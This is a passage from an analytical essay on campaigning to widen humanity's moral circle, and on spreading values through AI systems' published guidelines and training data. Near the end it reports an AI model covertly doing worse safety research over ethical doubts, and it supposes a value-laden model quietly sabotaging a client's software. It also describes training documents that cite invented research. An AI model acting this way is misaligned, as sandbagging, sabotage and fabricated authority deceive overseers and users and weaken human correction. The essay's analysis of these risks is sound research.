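Ben West, another commenter, thought Anthis's worry required three things to be true: arguments could persuade an AI's creators to widen their moral circle, the creators don't want to be persuaded, and the AI obeys that wish. West could imagine a religious believer wanting to keep believing even if the evidence was against it, but thought people were much less likely to resist persuasion in this way about concern for animals. AI safety researchers were already discussing coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. An AI that did this would find the good arguments by itself.

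Anthis answered that, even without resisting anything, the creators might fail to include values that lead to a wide circle. He didn't trust extrapolation to make up for this, because where people end up can depend heavily on where they start. A commenter called William_S thought that a reflection process is bad if its answers depend on whether a campaign happened beforehand, and that one that fails to reach a wide circle has "a serious bug". He concluded that people might do better to design a good process than to campaign.

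Lukas, a commenter affiliated with the Foundational Research Institute, objected that designers who require reflection to reach a particular result may override the goals of some of the people reflecting. He doubted that any deliberation is completely free and open-ended, and Anthis deferred to him. If starting points decide the result of reflection, advocacy matters a great deal, but a person who begins with a narrow moral circle could call a wide one a mistake. If they don't, Anthis can tell opponents that they would agree with him after enough thought, but his campaign loses most of its urgency.

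Another commenter questioned whether everyone needs a wide moral circle. If even 10% of people cared about digital minds, they could trade with the rest to have those minds treated decently, much as Baumann had argued about concessions that require little of the other side. Tomasik replied that 10% and 100% support could still lead to quite different policies, depending on how much the majority would have to give up and how strongly the minority felt.

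### What the 2021 paper added

*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) turned the strategy into an academic argument. It defines a community's moral circle as having expanded since an earlier time if some entities that then received less than full moral consideration now receive more. This definition leaves open whether the change was an improvement. It also counts gains without subtracting losses, so a society that abandoned a group of 1,000 and began to care about two groups of 100 would have expanded its circle, even though 800 fewer individuals would be inside it.

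Anthis and Paez also distinguish the moral circle people describe from the one their choices imply. In a 2017 survey, around 87% of American adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet the share who called themselves vegetarian had stayed at about 5–6% since 1999. With over 100 billion animals on factory farms, Anthis and Paez concluded that the circle implied by behaviour has clearly narrowed, even while stated concern seems to be growing in some societies. An advocate who measures success with opinion polls could miss this narrowing.

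A campaign for chickens would help digital minds in the far future only if concern for one excluded group makes concern for others more likely. The historical evidence for this consists largely of people who held several such views at once. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill opposed slavery and argued for women's equality and for moral concern for animals. William Wilberforce, who led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, also helped found the society that became the RSPCA. The psychological evidence is similar in kind. People who favour hierarchies among human groups also tend to hold prejudices about race and species, and belief in a strict division between humans and animals predicts racial prejudice in both children and adults.

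These are mostly correlations, and a general disposition towards compassion or equality would produce them even if success in one cause did nothing to help the next. Anthis and Paez acknowledged a version of this problem, which is that economic growth might have driven several moral changes at once. Other findings they cite suggest that people don't base their moral concern on sentience. On a scale of how far moral concern extends, people on average placed the environment above animals they regard as less sentient. A campaign could therefore make people care more about forests without making them more likely to care about software.

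Anthis and Paez also considered whether the circle could grow too wide. If a community shares limited resources with many new members who turn out not to matter morally, it wrongs those who do. They replied that one should weigh each policy by how likely the moral theories behind it are to be right, and that most people can accept that all sentient beings matter at least somewhat. They added that history contains far more wrongful exclusions than wrongful inclusions. That last claim is open to doubt, because they also mention that some societies now care less about dead ancestors and supernatural beings. If moral standing depends on sentience, including these was probably a mistake, and societies devoted a good deal of labour to them.

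### Antislavery as evidence about causes

Advocates of moral circle expansion often cite the abolition of slavery as evidence that a campaign can change values for centuries. In an early Sentience Institute study, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, Anthis and Anthis (2017) examined which factors led the British government to abolish the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself later, and what campaigners against animal farming could learn from them. They chose the movement because it was among the first of its kind to succeed, is well documented, and inspired others abroad. Those are good reasons to study it, but a study that starts from a famous success is a poor basis for estimating how often campaigns work, because it leaves out the movements that disappeared.

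Anthis and Paez noted that the British slave trade was highly profitable in the years before Parliament banned it, and concluded that moral campaigning mattered more than economics. Those profits are evidence against the theory that Britain gave up the trade because it had become unprofitable, but they don't rule out a subtler economic explanation. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) argue in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that the Industrial Revolution redistributed power in British society, giving groups with different values and little economic interest at stake the chance to push for abolition. These groups could have gained the power to end the trade even if it was still profitable.

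The historian Christopher Brown gives weight to both the campaigners and their circumstances. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, he describes a particular group that came together in the late 1780s and set out to persuade the authorities. He argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the political and moral conditions for the movement but didn't cause it. An equally dedicated group a few decades earlier might have achieved little.

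Why antislavery values spread also affects how likely they are to last. If they spread because industry gave power to people who already held them, they may depend on that distribution of power, which advanced AI could change again. If they spread mainly through argument, there is more reason to hope that they would survive such a change. The evidence doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth, and both are probably partly right.

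Whether a movement's organisations survive can also be a misleading measure of public support. Historians long dated the decline of British antislavery feeling to the first decade of Victoria's reign, when the abolitionist societies were fading. Voluntary Action History Society's *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (2013) calls it a mistake to judge public sympathy this way. A movement may shrink because it has won, and an institution can outlast the beliefs that created it.

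### A century of close votes

Laws are easier to track over time than beliefs. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

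The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. Freitas-Groff looked at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote probably had about as much support as one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between the two groups are likely to come from the result of the vote. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as campaigners brought back measures that had lost.

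*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023), a narrower study, found the same pattern in votes on land conservation. Places where a measure barely failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums than places where one barely passed, which suggests that losing campaigners often try again.

This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2013, but it measures how long a law lasts rather than how long a value lasts, which is what Tomasik's model requires. If the model used the 40% persistence figure anyway, Bob's 55 recruits would rise to about 138, compared with 550 under the tenfold discount Dickens took from Christiano.

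Freitas-Groff's results on how long policies persist can't be used to measure how long values persist. His design compares referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, so the laws differed a century later even though the two sets of voters had wanted nearly the same thing. His explanation for persistence is a further reason to separate policies from values. After a referendum, attention moves elsewhere and nobody bothers to reopen the question. He found no evidence that policies created their own support or that people changed their minds in response to them, and he concluded that many policies stay in place for reasons unrelated to what the electorate now wants. Policies that could be expected to attract more interest after the vote persisted less. He guessed that culture persists less than policy does.

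The study also does not test whether one moral victory leads to another. Freitas-Groff looked at whether the same policy, or a version of it, survived. A ban on small cages for hens might last a hundred years without making anyone more concerned about fish, let alone computer programs.

If inattention preserves laws, a campaign might still achieve something lasting without permanently changing anyone's values. Anthis and Paez had suggested seeking legal personhood for animals, partly because it could later make legal personhood for artificial minds easier to achieve. But the laws in the study lasted in American states that continued to exist, with courts and officials to apply them. Freitas-Groff warned that transformative AI could limit how long a policy matters, even one that would otherwise have remained law.

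## AI systems as the target of values spreading, 2022 to 2026

AI companies have begun to write down the values they want their systems to have. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model grades answers against written principles and the grades then shape its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now publish long accounts of how their models should behave, and more than a billion people use AI. Advocates who once had to persuade a society can now try to change these documents or the text from which a model learns.

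### Survival and flourishing

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes a more general version of Tomasik's comparison by splitting the value of the future into two factors. MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, wrote parts of the series with Fin Moorhouse. *Surviving* is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, whether through extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control. *Flourishing* is how good the future will be on average if that doesn't happen, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. The expected value of the future is Surviving × Flourishing.

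For illustration, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which are close to his own views. Removing every threat to survival would then gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Making the surviving future perfect would gain 72% (90% × 80%), or 36 times as much. If Surviving is 95% and Flourishing is 5%, the ratio is 361.

MacAskill's model has the same structure as Tomasik's P × (U/N + E), with Surviving in place of P and Flourishing in place of the bracket. In both models, increasing either factor by a given percentage adds the same value. But Surviving can rise by at most a quarter, while Flourishing can rise tenfold. Tomasik measured the value of the future by what Bob happens to want, whereas MacAskill leaves open what the best future would contain.

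The figure of 36 measures the total possible gain, which no donor could achieve in full. On the same figures, cutting the risk to survival by one percentage point is worth as much as raising Flourishing by an eighth of a percentage point, but the essays don't measure what either would cost. MacAskill considers tractability the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

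He adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worth less than average. That seems right if the threat is a war between great powers, but less so if it is a danger that would surprise even a well-run civilisation.

Christiano's 2013 guess also implied a Flourishing of roughly 10%. At that level, Bob needed about 50,000 lasting recruits to match a 0.1% improvement in the odds of survival. Recruiting supporters one at a time is therefore a poor response to a wide gap between the likely future and the best one. It would be better to look for something that could change the whole future at once, and the values of powerful AI systems are an obvious candidate.

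### Why the essays expect little agreement

Flourishing would be high without any advocacy if most people eventually worked out what is best and acted on it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in the series, gives several reasons to doubt that they will.

People with very different outlooks agree today that health, wealth and freedom are good, largely because these help with almost any goal. Once technology has supplied them in abundance, people will have to choose what to pursue for its own sake. Someone who values pleasure might build minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences, and someone who values satisfied preferences might see little worth in those minds.

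Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the federal government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot are still close together, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will have put them far apart. (The comparison assumes that good arguments don't pull everyone towards the same place, which is the point in dispute.)

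Past moral progress offers limited reassurance about the future. People today judge the past by modern values, so history naturally appears to have moved in the right direction. Much of that change also came from groups protesting on their own behalf, which chickens can't do, and engineers might design digital minds that never complain. Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people with different values could still follow sound advice to different conclusions, or ignore it.

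In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of a surviving future below 1% of what it could be. Arguments for optimism later raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. He and Moorhouse think a mostly great future is most likely if some people aim at what is best and trade with everyone else. An early lock-in could prevent this by fixing the outcome before people have reflected or traded.

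MacAskill still does not recommend campaigning for a favourite vision of the future. He thinks that committing to one today would be a great mistake, and proposes aiming for *viatopia*, a state from which society can steer itself towards very good outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In such a state, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could thrive, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. The series discusses measures such as preventing autocracy after the arrival of advanced AI, making commitments explicitly temporary, governing the settlement of space, and using AI to help people deliberate.

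People with opposed values could all want this, so the objection that it is a zero-sum contest mostly doesn't apply. But MacAskill also wants advanced AI to have "good, reflective values", which requires someone to decide what those values are.

### What the companies have written down

Very few people make that decision at present. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It names five human authors, credits several Claude models and many other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. Advocates outside the company may therefore have some way to influence those values. Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), a small group that tries to make AI models care about non-human beings, reports "many contacts at frontier labs" in its funding appeal, *Compassion in Machine Learning*.

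The constitution already includes something that advocates of moral circle expansion would want. It lists 14 values for Claude to weigh when a request might cause harm, including "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings", and it includes harm to non-human beings among the costs to consider. The wording would cover digital minds if they are sentient. But the list is in no particular order and assigns no weights, and it also includes personal autonomy, creativity and the benefits of innovation, so a model could follow it faithfully and still help design a more efficient chicken farm.

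OpenAI frames its guidance around people. Its *Model Spec* (2025) opened its list of absolute limits with human safety and human rights. A year later, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of those affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. None of the five values mentions animals, though "those affected" could include them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

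Anthis and Lewis had disagreed over whether to persuade the public or the designers. The answer depended partly on whose values an AI system would follow. Both companies combine users' intentions with values they choose themselves, so neither audience is clearly the wrong one to persuade.

Changes that advocates win in either document may not last long. OpenAI reorganised its Spec within a year, and Askell and colleagues expect the constitution to keep changing in important ways. A sentence added in 2026 affects the far future only if it survives such revisions or shapes a system that later fixes its values in place.

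### Writing for the model

Advocates can also bypass the people who write these documents and produce text for training the model itself. Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text, and later train it on examples of good answers. In between, they sometimes train it on documents chosen for a purpose, a stage called midtraining. The organisation Sentient Futures is collecting material for this stage. In *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, it invites the public to generate stories and essays about AI systems that protect animals and digital minds, offers $5,000 in prizes, and plans to give the collection to AI companies.

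To find out whether such text works, researchers need a way to measure a model's concern for animals. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes an early attempt, AnimalHarmBench. Of its 4,350 questions, 1,850 come from animal-related Reddit communities, and the researchers built the other 2,500 by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios. Other language models grade the answers.

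A later version, now called ANIMA, has fewer questions and tests moral reasoning more directly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used 26 questions on subjects such as farming, city planning and encounters with unfamiliar species. A language model marks each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, including whether it considers the animals' interests and whether it gives more weight to harm to many than to harm to few. Answers score badly if they refuse the question or extend concern to things that are not plausibly sentient.

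Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who work at Compassion in Machine Learning, used the benchmark to compare two ways of teaching compassion to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents in the style of institutional reports and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals, as a commercial model would receive.

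| Ordinary training examples afterwards | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 |

The documents worked far better than the questions and answers at first, but about five-sixths of that advantage was gone after 2,500 ordinary training examples, and the remaining gap after 5,000 was not statistically significant. The group says in its funding appeal that its improvements persist through this kind of training, but these results don't support that claim for the documents' advantage.

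These results don't show that all the compassion disappeared, however, because both copies had received some form of compassion training. A separate comparison with a model trained on documents about urban density is a better test. The model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on ANIMA, against 44.8% for the urban density model. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards humans, though they never mentioned humans, and that effect persisted after later training.

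The comparison in the table wasn't equal either, because the model trained on documents had about 27 times as much relevant text in its training. Nobody has yet checked the automatic marking against human experts, and results from a single small model are weak evidence about the largest ones. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite an earlier experiment by other researchers in which values learned from documents did persist through later training, and they suspect that the order of training explains the difference. This matters to advocates because persuading a company to include some documents achieves little if its routine training then erases their effect.

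Another problem is that the documents cited invented research. They described findings that AI systems trained to be helpful, honest and harmless naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, but never told the model to care about animals. A template attributed such findings to institutions picked at random from a list. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found appeals to authority especially effective. Inventing findings is closer to the deceptive campaigning Tomasik criticised than to the persuasion he thought people would welcome. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that any other movement could use the same method, and call for companies to disclose such training and involve many parties in choosing the values.

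### When every side can persuade cheaply

Public attitudes, including attitudes to digital minds, still matter where a model follows its users. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient. 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported banning it. Many people seem more willing to prevent such minds than to welcome them, and respondents could support rights for a hypothetical being without giving anything up.

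AI systems could also do the persuading. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, world championship debaters and others in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. They were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Most of the advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length.

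People have to agree to such a conversation, though. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) split 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

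An advocate's bottleneck is therefore attention. A small movement can now afford an AI that persuades better than anyone it could have hired, but it still has to find people willing to listen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects in studies have appeared in the real world. The small covert effect could still do harm. If it held at scale and somebody controlled a chatbot with a billion users, one percentage point would be ten million people. An opinion about economic policy is not a basic value, so neither number shows how far moral concern would move or how long the change would last.

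Easier persuasion also changes Tomasik's calculation less than it seems to. If AI makes every movement's campaign ten times as effective, each movement's share of influence over the future may stay roughly the same. A group that adopts AI first could gain influence for a while. A group with little to say, or whose aims repel listeners, might lose influence.

Advocates also cannot count on the truth to win. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories, and accuracy gave no consistent advantage. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to try. Developers can therefore give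 accurate arguments an advantage. That helps a campaigner whose case rests on facts about animal pain, but it does little to settle whether pain matters more than freedom, because both sides of that question can be accurate.

The constitution would rule out some of these uses. Under it, Claude should be wary of promoting its own views, because a system that talks to so many people could have an outsized effect on society. Claude may still write a persuasive essay for a user who asks for one. Claude is supposed to care about animal welfare, but it can't covertly promote it under these rules.

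### Values that depend on alignment

In 2018 Anthis compared moral circle expansion and alignment as rival uses of money. But anyone who tries to spread values through AI systems also needs alignment to work. Askell and colleagues warn that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution's ideals. A clause about sentient beings affects behaviour only as far as training puts it into effect, so progress on alignment gives every written value, good or bad, more influence.

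The two kinds of work also have different funding sources. Brazilek and Tidmarsh relied on philanthropic grants, several private donors and borrowed processors. Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to make it do what customers want, and they pay for some alignment work. This difference in funding fits Tomasik's old point about neglect and helps explain why an experiment with a small model and a few thousand documents counts as one of the field's main results.

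A model with strong moral views of its own may be harder to control, so the constitution tells Claude to put human oversight above its broader ethical judgement for now. Training could unintentionally give a model mistaken values, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. Claude may disagree openly or decline to help, but it should not undermine legitimate oversight even when it is confident it is right. OpenAI reported a real example of the danger in November 2026, when it said that one of its models had covertly done worse work on some safety research, apparently in connection with ethical doubts about the tasks.

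If an advocate made a model care intensely about chickens and did nothing else, the model might quietly sabotage a poultry company's software. Brazilek and Tidmarsh looked for side effects of this sort and found no significant change in their model's scores for power-seeking or for accepting correction. That is mildly reassuring, but a small chatbot answering test questions has few opportunities for sabotage. Their group also tries to teach models moral humility, partly so that the models don't resist correction or lock in today's values.

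Oversight limits what values spreading can achieve through AI. The safeguards that let people correct a model's mistaken values also let a later owner or government remove its concern for animals, so advocates may not achieve the lasting change on which Tomasik's argument depends. They could avoid that risk only by making the values hard to remove, which would also make any mistake in them hard to correct.
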